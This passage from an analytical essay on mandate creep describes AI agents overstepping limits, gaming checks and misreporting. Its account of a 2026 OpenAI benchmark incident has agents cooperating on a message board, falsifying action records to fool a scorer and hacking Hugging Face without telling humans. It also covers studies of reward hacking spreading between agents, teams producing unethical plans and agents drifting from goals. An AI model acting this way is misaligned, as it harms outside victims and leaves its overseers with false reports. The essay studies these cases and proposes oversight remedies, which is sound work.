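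The label's scope is some evidence that it was meant as punishment. If the department disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have stopped buying from the company, but the label also stops other companies from using Claude in their defence work. The government could answer that a model its maker can restrict is as risky in a contractor's system as in the government's own. That answer would be stronger if Hegseth had let Anthropic reply before he decided.

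Neither side's conduct fits the definition of mandate creep well. Anthropic's restrictions became fewer during the negotiations, at least by its own account, and its leaders decided which to keep. Hegseth used the supply-chain power against Anthropic openly and in one step. If Congress never gave him that power, he exceeded his mandate, but that would be a breach rather than creep. Creep could follow if the Washington ruling stands and officials apply the label to one contractor after another over smaller and smaller disagreements.

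### Creep, revision or dispute

None of the four is a proven case of mandate creep.

| Case | Result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the police | Revision, partly disclosed late | Evidence that reviewers loosened the criteria on their own |
| Age and identity checks | Open revision | Evidence that nobody senior approved the later additions |
| Sharing on copied models | Disputed | A record of what all six members agreed to |
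| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Disputed, but as a possible breach of a legal power | A rehearing by the full appeals court |

This is weak evidence that creep is rare at AI companies. The public knows about these four because somebody announced them, leaked them or went to court. A team whose mandate widens without a decision has nothing to announce, and its members may not know there is anything to leak.

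## Do groups of AI agents widen their tasks in the same way?

In July 2026 a group of AI agents at OpenAI widened their task in about three days, a process that usually takes a company's staff months or years. To test hacking skill, OpenAI had told each agent to break into a practice program. By 11 July about 700 of them had joined an attack on the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no person had told them to. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, which provides unusually direct evidence of how a group came to exceed its instructions.

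### From a hacking test to an attack

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, after working at OpenAI's offices.

The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. It gives an agent a program with a particular flaw and tells the agent to use only that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, which proves that the break-in worked. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, and each was supposed to work alone. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

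On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message where other agents could find it, asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part, with over 70,000 messages and files sent.

At first the agents mostly asked each other for help. They soon found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that this happened within four hours. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had got their answers, so hundreds of them started joint projects to fool the scorer.

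On 9 July one agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain clues. The next day another found working login details for the site, and on 11 July the agents got into the company's servers. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined the attack. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

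The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any check on how they got their answers, so they could have earned full marks by submitting what they already had. Hundreds of agents attacked a company largely because they shared this mistake, and none of their experiments on the scorer corrected it.

The group's behaviour meets all three conditions for mandate creep. The instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program. The group first asked for help, then shared answers, studied the scorer, looked for login details and finally carried out the attack. Nobody at OpenAI decided on any of this. But individual agents often took a much shorter path. Some that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July found the attack already under way and quickly joined it, which is closer to an outright breach. New employees can likewise inherit a widened task without having seen any of the steps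 that widened it.

### Why the agents joined

The investigators had AI systems examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Login details or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
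| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Most of these motives relate to the original task, though often loosely. Many agents had no clear idea how getting into Hugging Face would help them. The first agent to run its own code on the company's servers reasoned that even if everything else failed, it might find something new there and could "help broader ecosystem".

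The agents also began to treat the message board as the source of their mandate. They gave each other assignments, told each other to hold off, and vetoed each other's plans. One agent that had obtained login details for another company's service noted that nothing on the board prohibited using them outside Hugging Face, but it didn't ask whether OpenAI would have allowed it. Another agent, under pressure to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, wrote, "We should obey collective."

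In *Position*, a paper on the security of AI agents, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that whether an action is legitimate depends on who asked for it and which task it serves, so nobody can judge it from the action alone. For example, a support agent investigating why one user can't log in may look up that user's account settings. If it decides that the password policy is the real problem and changes it for the whole organisation, it has given itself a new task. By this standard, requests on the message board had no authority, however sensible they sounded. But an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases. Some agents may have mistaken the requests for legitimate instructions.

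A few agents held back. One concluded that another agent was doing something malicious and stayed out of the attack. A second agent kept using stolen login details but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because of the ethical risks.

The group even stopped one member from going too far, though by its own standards rather than OpenAI's. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first appears to have obeyed. The vetoing agent used the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face login details, so it presumably objected to manipulating a person but not to hacking a company.

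No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others thought they had no way to reach anyone, although they didn't look for one. Still others treated the board as the proper place to report a problem.

This is somewhat like pluralistic ignorance, in which people keep quiet about their doubts because they think everyone else agrees. The agents could read each other's messages but not each other's reasoning, where many of the doubts appeared. But the investigators did not measure what agents believed about each other, so an agent that wrote "peers doing it" and carried on may have known that the others had doubts too.

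### Deception or shared framing?

Many of the agents clearly didn't think the attack was part of their job, so their shared framing was not purely sincere. They shared a justification for crossing a limit they had recognised. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

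The agents also tried to deceive the scorer by working on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain false entries, though all those the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people, and the clearest examples were aimed at Hugging Face. In one, an agent proposed a malicious change to the company's code and described it as temporary diagnostics.

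Deceiving a scorer is more like deceiving people than it sounds. OpenAI would have used the scores to judge what its models could do, so a false pass would have misled its researchers. A person investigating the agents would also have read some of the same falsified records. The agents may never have thought about those people, but they were trying to give a false account of their work to a system that scored it for OpenAI.

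This makes the incident an unusual mixture of deception and shared framing. In the invented screening team, the head lied and her staff sincerely believed her, but here the same agent could admit in its reasoning that it was breaking a rule, accept the group's justification, and plan to hide the breach from the scorer. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, so that reasoning is better evidence than messages people write when they expect a lawyer to see them. However, a model's written reasoning can still leave out what actually caused its behaviour.

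The investigation had serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Their agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the removals they noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

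They needed those models because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught them. These weaknesses matter most for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, since an overly charitable analyst would have reported the same thing. The number of messages is more reliable because it comes directly from the board.

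### Would the agents have done this alone?

Impossible tasks and the rewards used in training might explain the attack better than being in a group does. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating, and the search led many of them to the message board. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents ended up there, so the 90% that joined the attack were 90% of a largely self-selected group. METR analysed only agents that had used the board, so its report can't show what agents with equally impossible tasks did if they never found the board.

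The agents also kept creating message boards. OpenAI had wiped an earlier one on 6 July, when it replaced a system that agents had overloaded. By the evening of 8 July, agents had created two more, and the founder of the main one did not know about the other. OpenAI says agents had been using such boards in training since May. This pattern is hard to attribute to one persuasive agent, and suggests that the causes were something the agents shared, such as their tasks or training.

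Training could have contributed in two ways. First, models may learn to cheat when cheating earns them a reward. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training later misbehaved in unrelated ways. Second, Redwood Research has suggested that training models to work as subagents, which take instructions from other agents, may have taught them to comply with their peers and copy them. If so, the group and the training are parts of one explanation, since the training would have made the agents easy to influence. OpenAI has withheld some details of how it trained the main model, so outsiders can't test either idea directly.

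Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain if each agent is considered alone. Several risked their own tasks to gather information that could only help others. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. A model that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this. But many of these agents thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they may have believed they were giving up very little.

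An experiment can separate the two explanations by giving agents the same impossible task and varying what they see of their colleagues. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

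All the agents used the same OpenAI model and faced a test they could not pass honestly. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those that could see a record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated when the record showed a cheat that had been accepted, and 4% did when it showed only honest work. An impossible task alone therefore wasn't enough to make most of these agents cheat.

Large groups are also more likely to contain the first cheat. If 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would do so is

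1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 0.69.

Among 1,200 such agents, at least one would almost certainly cheat. If the others can see and copy the cheat, a rare fault in one agent can become the normal behaviour of the group.

But Vaid also found that agents could be led to cheat without colleagues. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading one extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents in a team saw an empty record without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The prospect of a reward therefore mattered a great deal by itself. Part of the group's influence was technical, because a teammate's cheat shows how to pass the test. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised the number who cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, and adding that it came from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference.

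Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing an earlier cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially early on. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had not been marked as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody gave a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

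Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In networks of 256 agents where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

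Whether agents cheated also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw another agent's cheat accepted. A model can therefore recognise that its task is impossible and still follow the rule, even after seeing another agent cheat successfully.

The most likely explanation for the Hugging Face attack is that impossible tasks gave the agents a motive to cheat, and the group gave them methods and a justification. An attack on that scale also required a group. The experiments are a fairly good guide to how rule-breaking spreads but a poor guide to how far it can go, because the agents that wrote forbidden code were still working on their assigned problem and did not go on to attack another company.

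### Teams against single agents

A team can also overlook its limits when nobody has cheated and its task is possible. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to teams of AI agents and to single agents running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, based on real enforcement actions by American federal agencies, a simulated consultancy advised a client whose business goals conflicted with other people's interests. In the other two, a software team built a news recommendation system and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

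With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the researchers scored ethics from 1 to 7 by how well a proposal followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and the teams' proposals scored 2.92 points lower than the single agents'. Single agents refused more often, and refusals earned high ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points without refusals. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also judged the teams' work less ethical.

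In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. It had noticed that it made the most money from poorer customers, who often extended their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and suggested fairer products. A team of agents proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes, offering them repeated refinancing, and preparing paperwork to defend the scheme to regulators.

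Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to how the teams divided and coordinated their work. An agent assigned to search the web or project revenues tended to focus only on that task. Agents with broader roles sometimes raised ethical concerns, but other agents ignored their emails or stopped including them. A single agent had to consider the whole request, so it could not treat the objection as another agent's responsibility.

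In one version of the news system, one agent wrote in the documentation that the system would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked misleading articles higher. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for the single agent. The ranking could have been a programming mistake that nobody caught.

The software teams already reviewed each other's work, but this didn't prevent such failures. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the code without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one case an agent approved a strategy that maximised misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced one. The researchers suggest that having a reviewer may make agents less careful, because each assumes somebody else is responsible for ethics. They state that simply adding review did not close the gap, but they give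 no figures for that test, so the evidence comes mainly from these transcripts. In contrast, the reviewer in Vaid's experiment caught nearly every cheat, but the other agents could still see what it had rejected.

The gap depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but was as large as before in the news task. Two OpenAI models mostly showed no gap, though one of them, GPT-4.1, had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a team. All of these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap would be today. They better support the more general point in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group may lack safety properties that each of its members has.

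These teams did not clearly widen their tasks. The bank had asked for a profitable strategy, and the team gave it one, while the single agent did less than the bank wanted. The team crossed a limit set by Anthropic, which had trained the model not to help with such schemes. The study is therefore stronger evidence that teams can disregard a limit than that they take on new purposes.

### When one agent acts alone

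Single agents have also exceeded their tasks, sometimes for reasons many people would admire. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports its pre-release tests of the model. In one simulation, the model worked in a drug company's clinical-trial operations, found evidence that the company was falsifying safety data, and emailed the American drug regulator without being asked to. But its instructions had told it to act boldly in service of its values, and Anthropic had seen this kind of behaviour mainly when the model had both powerful tools and a prompt like this.

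The agent went straight to the regulator, so this is a breach or a generous reading of a vague mandate rather than mandate creep. An operator who tells an agent to follow its conscience has arguably allowed it to report a crime, but one who only wants it to check trial records has not. The agent may also be wrong, since it sees only a few files and can't easily find out whether there is an innocent explanation.

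When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, the tendencies they examined included whistleblowing, self-preservation and helping people misuse a model (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025). *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) found that rates of whistleblowing varied widely between families of models. Agents contacted outsiders more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when they had a complex task or a detailed procedure to follow. A clearly defined task therefore seems to help keep an agent within its mandate.

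It is consistent to worry both about agents that report wrongdoing and about the agents in the Hugging Face attack that told nobody, because it matters whom an agent tells. Alerting its own user or operator gives whoever gave it the mandate a chance to decide what to do, whereas an agent that emails a regulator has already made that decision itself.

Agents in groups do sometimes object. The technology site tbreak described *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), in which agents shared a library of methods for proving mathematical results. They had solved 37 problems legitimately when one agent's way of fooling the automatic grader spread through the library. The group then cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents protested by checking for fake proofs, warning others, filing complaints or refusing to take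 part, but they couldn't stop the cheating because they had no way to enforce the rules.

A single agent can also drift gradually from its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this by having AI agents manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent had a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but no instruction to switch. The researchers compared its investments with those it made without this pressure. An agent that put 80% of its available budget into suitable companies without pressure and 60% with it had a drift score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, where 0 meant no drift.

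All four models drifted to some extent. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the instructions stated it only briefly, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to reduce emissions. Instructions that strongly emphasised the goal reduced drift in every model, and the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Another version of the experiment resembles goal displacement, in which a means becomes an end. The agent first had to make money as a temporary step towards reducing emissions, then return to its original goal. Agents that spent longer making money drifted further from that goal. Some of this drift was inaction, because agents failed to sell the polluting companies they had bought while making money. A human department can similarly keep an old programme running because continuing requires no new decision.

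*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated Arike and colleagues' simulation with newer models and found that they mostly resisted the pressure. But many of them drifted from their goal when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted and were shown a record of its decisions.

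## How can drift be noticed and checked?

People who take over a job usually accept it as they find it, much like the agents that inherited a fund from a drifting predecessor. Noticing the drift requires comparing the work with the mandate, so the organisation has to write the mandate down and record any later changes.

### A mandate, a log and a count

One page would be enough for the hypothetical screening team's written mandate. It would set out the team's purpose, classifier and limits, and state that only the board's risk committee may change them. It should also list the requests the committee has refused, because otherwise the record of them is lost when the people who remember them leave.

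A log then needs one line for each change in what the team does. If somebody had kept one for the screening team, it might have looked like this by the end of October:

| Date | What changed | Part of the mandate affected | Who approved it | Committee's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | Classifier blocks at a lower score | None, since the mandate permits a classifier | Head of team | Not needed |
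| 9 June | Classifier blocks whole virology topics | Duty to answer ordinary biology questions | Head of team | None |
| 3 August | Team keeps suspicious conversations past thirty days | Deletion limit | Company lawyers, on legality only | None |
| 24 August | Team adds notes on what users seem to want | Deletion limit | Nobody | None |
| 12 October | Team advises sales on a customer | Purpose | Head of team | None |

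A committee member could read this in a minute and see four changes the committee never decided on. It is safer not to ask the team which changes count as extensions, because people who share a framing won't log what they see as their ordinary work. Instead, software can record every change to the classifier's settings, the deletion schedule and the list of people who can open the files, and someone outside the team can fill in the last two columns. This would still miss the salesman's question in October, because nobody changed a setting to answer it.

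When people compare figures or policies over time, the baseline matters more than the method. Suppose the team blocks 2% of biology questions at first and increases that share by a fifth every quarter. Anyone who compares each quarter with the last sees the same modest rise, but after eight quarters the team blocks 8.6% (2% × 1.2⁸), more than four times the original share. A rule to report any quarterly rise above 25% would never produce a report, while a rule to report when the share has doubled since the start would produce one after a year.

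To check a policy document for drift, a reader can list every promise in the original text and mark each one as kept, loosened, moved or dropped in the current version. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has made this somewhat easier. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish any material change to their safety framework within 30 days, with a justification. Outsiders still have to work out for themselves how far the changes add up.

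Outsiders can also compare a company's policy with its actions. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods. That may well be true, but a company that interprets its own ambiguous limits has a lot of freedom to move them.

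Staff can also change how they apply a policy without changing its wording, and the only way to detect this is to count the actions that fall outside the policy's original purpose. Each quarter, someone outside the team could draw 200 of its actions at random and check each against that purpose. If 12 fall outside it, the true share is probably between 3% and 10%. Even if the true share is only 1%, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one such action (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), compared with about 40% for a sample of 50. The checker's own standard may also drift, as participants' standards did in the experiments with coloured dots. Mixing in some old cases with known verdicts would reveal this. No AI company appears to publish such a count, so the case for it rests on these calculations rather than on evidence from practice.

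### Who reviews the reviewers?

The main argument for bringing in an outsider is that the people who keep the log may share the framing it is meant to expose. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside firm could check whether an AI company is following its own framework. The paper distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework is good enough. A company could pass a compliance review with a framework too weak to pass an adequacy review.

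The reviewer's access largely determines what the review can find. Organisation charts and board minutes are easy to provide and reveal little sensitive information, but Homewood and colleagues warn that a reviewer who sees only these high-level documents may miss "behavioral drift". Internal reports and approval emails show whether a procedure exists, while staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish, show whether anyone uses it. System logs and tests of the models provide the most detailed evidence but also carry the greatest security risk. In the screening team's case, a reviewer would find only "customer consultations: 14" in the minutes, but could learn what that meant by spending an afternoon with the sales department.

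The reviewer also has to turn promises into something they can check. For example, a company may promise to keep a model's safety case (the argument that the model is safe enough to use) accurate after release. It could support this promise with controls such as two named people who monitor the safety case and a quarterly review of likely threats. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls. Without specific controls to test, the review can become a box-ticking exercise.

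Much of the evidence that reviews help comes from other industries. Employees tend to work better when they expect an audit, and some tell a reviewer things they have not told their managers. But auditors want to keep large clients, employees may censor themselves, and people may behave well only around the time of the review. Reviewers are also a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

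Under the proposal, the company would choose the reviewer, decide what the reviewer sees and control what the public learns. In the least demanding version, an accounting firm reads high-level documents and the company announces that a review took place. This would probably miss mandate creep altogether. In the most demanding version, technical experts join the accountants every year and examine all the types of evidence, and the company publishes a summary. The company also delays some work until it complies in key areas, but it could limit these delays to findings it agrees with. That is a large concession, but it may be needed to get any company to volunteer. By May 2025, only Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to reviews of this kind.

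Incidents need a different kind of inquiry, one that establishes why something happened. METR proposed such inquiries on 28 July 2026, a month before its report on the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out how the agents' reasoning evolved, whether the agents deceived people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that this could take months, and suggests narrower early investigations to give the public basic facts sooner.

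Its own work shows how far companies control such access.

| Review | Who set the scope | What a company could keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | METR designed the exercise, and each company agreed to take part | Any non-public information about itself; it could also withdraw without METR telling anyone |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI chose the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions | Any non-public information, apart from the general terms of the investigation |

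METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results of the pilot. In it, METR called the arrangement an improvement because no company could veto publication. It also admitted that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relationships had affected its decisions. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private report had over 100, and commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR stood by its conclusions but disclosed that it had been conscious of not wanting to deter companies from inviting investigators in future.

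This candour makes the reports more credible, and outsiders do find things insiders miss. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, they found new vulnerabilities at both companies. But reviewers who depend on a company's invitation can't insist on examining things it doesn't want them to see.

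Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is a little too strong for the Hugging Face attack, since the victim had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. The claim fits drift much better, because drift often has no victim who knows what happened. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Congress can already do some of this, and in September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack. But a congressional committee is poorly equipped to read a thousand transcripts.

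California has started more modestly, with a new law that tells a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for approving outside reviewers, called "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Companies may pay an approved reviewer market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The reviewer must report to the state each year on its methods and funding. If it removes anything from that report, it must explain the kind of material and the reason, and keep the original for five years. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by 2029 (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). These rules should make reviewers more trustworthy, but companies don't have to hire one.

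### Purpose limits in EU data law

European law already has a detailed test for one kind of creep. Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists what they must consider when they want to use it for something new. Put together, the test works roughly as follows:

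1. Establish what purpose the organisation gave when it collected the data. European regulators advised in 2013 that phrases such as "IT-security purposes" are usually too vague.
2. Decide whether the new use serves a different purpose. If it doesn't, no compatibility test is necessary.
3. If it does, check whether the person has consented to it, or whether a law that meets certain conditions permits it.
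4. If neither applies, consider the link between the old and new purposes, the setting in which the organisation collected the data and its relationship with the person, how sensitive the data is, what could happen to the person, and whether there are safeguards such as encryption.
5. If the purposes are incompatible, stop, or obtain consent. If they are compatible, tell people about the new purpose before starting.

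Suppose the screening team falls under the GDPR. Using stored conversations to debug the classifier would probably pass, because the purpose is close to the original one and the user would suffer little harm. Using them to advise the sales department would probably fail, because this has little to do with preventing a biological attack, users would not expect it, and somebody could lose a contract over a question they asked a chatbot. The GDPR protects people, so the start-up's staff might have a claim, but the start-up would not.

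The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar case in 2022. Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, had copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server fault. It then forgot to delete the copy, and an ethical hacker accessed it in 2019. The court held that testing and correcting errors could be compatible with the original purpose if they had a concrete and sufficiently close link to it. But Digi could not keep the copy for longer than it needed for the tests. The purpose test alone would have allowed this drift, which is a good reason to give a mandate a deletion limit as well as a purpose test.

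Organisations first apply the test to themselves, and some ignore it. In late 2021, police in Mainz, Germany, were looking for witnesses after a man had a fatal fall outside a restaurant. Through the local health office, they obtained the details of 21 guests from Luca, a coronavirus contact-tracing app, although German law reserved that data for contact tracing. Prosecutors later admitted that this had no legal basis. The rule did not prevent the misuse, but it was so specific that nobody could seriously defend the misuse once journalists found out.

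Legislators can change the purpose. The EU built Eurodac, a fingerprint database, to work out which country should handle an asylum claim, and in 2013 it passed a law letting police search it to investigate serious crimes. Critics objected strongly, arguing among other things that the change treated asylum seekers as suspects. It was still a revision rather than drift, because the legislature debated it and voted. The GDPR doesn't apply to a team that only changes which topics a classifier blocks, but the team's mandate could impose the same discipline by requiring staff to explain how a new activity is linked to the old purpose and who it might harm.

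### Do expiry dates work?

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. People who want to keep the power then have to ask for its renewal, whereas otherwise people who object to it would have to persuade the mandate-giver to act. Renewal is often routine, though nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how often.

Under a 1976 act, a national emergency in the United States lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Renewal is easy because the president both uses the power and extends it. President Carter declared an emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Roughly half of all the emergencies declared under the act were still in force in 2025. The act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress has mostly ignored this requirement.

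Giving the decision to somebody else helps, though not always. After bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham in November 1974, the British Parliament passed an emergency terrorism act that it intended to last six months. It renewed or replaced the act for a quarter of a century, until it passed a permanent law. Members of Parliament had a vote each time, but few wanted to be responsible for ending the powers just before the next attack. The same unequal blame keeps a compliance department from dropping a useless check.

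The USA PATRIOT Act has a more mixed record. Congress passed it in 2001 with sixteen surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two. One of those two allowed the government to obtain business records, and the government secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. After Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013, the next expiry date gave its opponents leverage. Congress let the power lapse briefly in June 2015, then restored it in a law that ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 it allowed the remaining provisions to expire.

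The phone programme continued past several expiry dates because most of the public and many legislators didn't know how the government was using the power. Once they knew, the expiry date mattered a great deal. Texas tries to provide this information routinely. A commission with its own staff reviews state agencies, usually every twelve years, and publishes a report before the legislature decides whether each agency should continue. Since 1977 the state has abolished about forty agencies and merged or transferred more. Most agencies survive the review, as they should if most do useful work.

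For the screening team, this would mean giving the list of blocked topics an expiry date. Before each renewal, someone outside the team would tell the committee how many harmless questions the list had blocked. Without that count, the committee would probably renew the list every year.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

All these checks work better if someone inside the organisation is willing to object. Each member of a group may believe they alone have doubts, so a common recommendation is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the proposal whatever they privately think.

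Charles Schwenk, a management scholar, pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. People who received a devil's advocate's critique made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. The results were inconclusive for dialectical inquiry, in which somebody builds a full counter-plan from opposite assumptions. Having a devil's advocate thus seems better than having none, and it takes little effort.

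A sincere dissenter is probably even better than an appointed devil's advocate. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people openly assigned to disagree. In one study, groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one whom the group knew to believe the assigned position. In a related study, a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for the view they already held. Members can answer a devil's advocate's arguments and feel that they have considered the other side.

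Later experiments support this. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2002 that groups whose members really disagreed searched for information in a more balanced way than groups with a devil's advocate, though having a devil's advocate helped somewhat. In 2006 he and other colleagues gave groups hidden-profile tasks, where each member holds facts that the others lack. Groups that began with different preferences found the best answer more often than groups that began in agreement, even when nobody had initially preferred that answer. Disagreement seems to make people share facts they would otherwise keep to themselves.

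These experiments measured the quality of ideas and decisions among people who mostly had no career at stake, so they don't show whether a real team would stop expanding its work. A 1986 comparison by David Schweiger and colleagues also found a drawback to dissent. Groups that used structured conflict made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied and less keen to work together again.

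An organisation can't order sincere disagreement, but it can find people who already disagree. Before the screening team started keeping files, its head could have asked each member to write down privately whether the mandate allowed this. If two of the six had answered no, one of them could have made that case to the committee. If all six had answered yes, the head could reasonably have appointed a devil's advocate instead.

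### Boards, trusts and attorneys general

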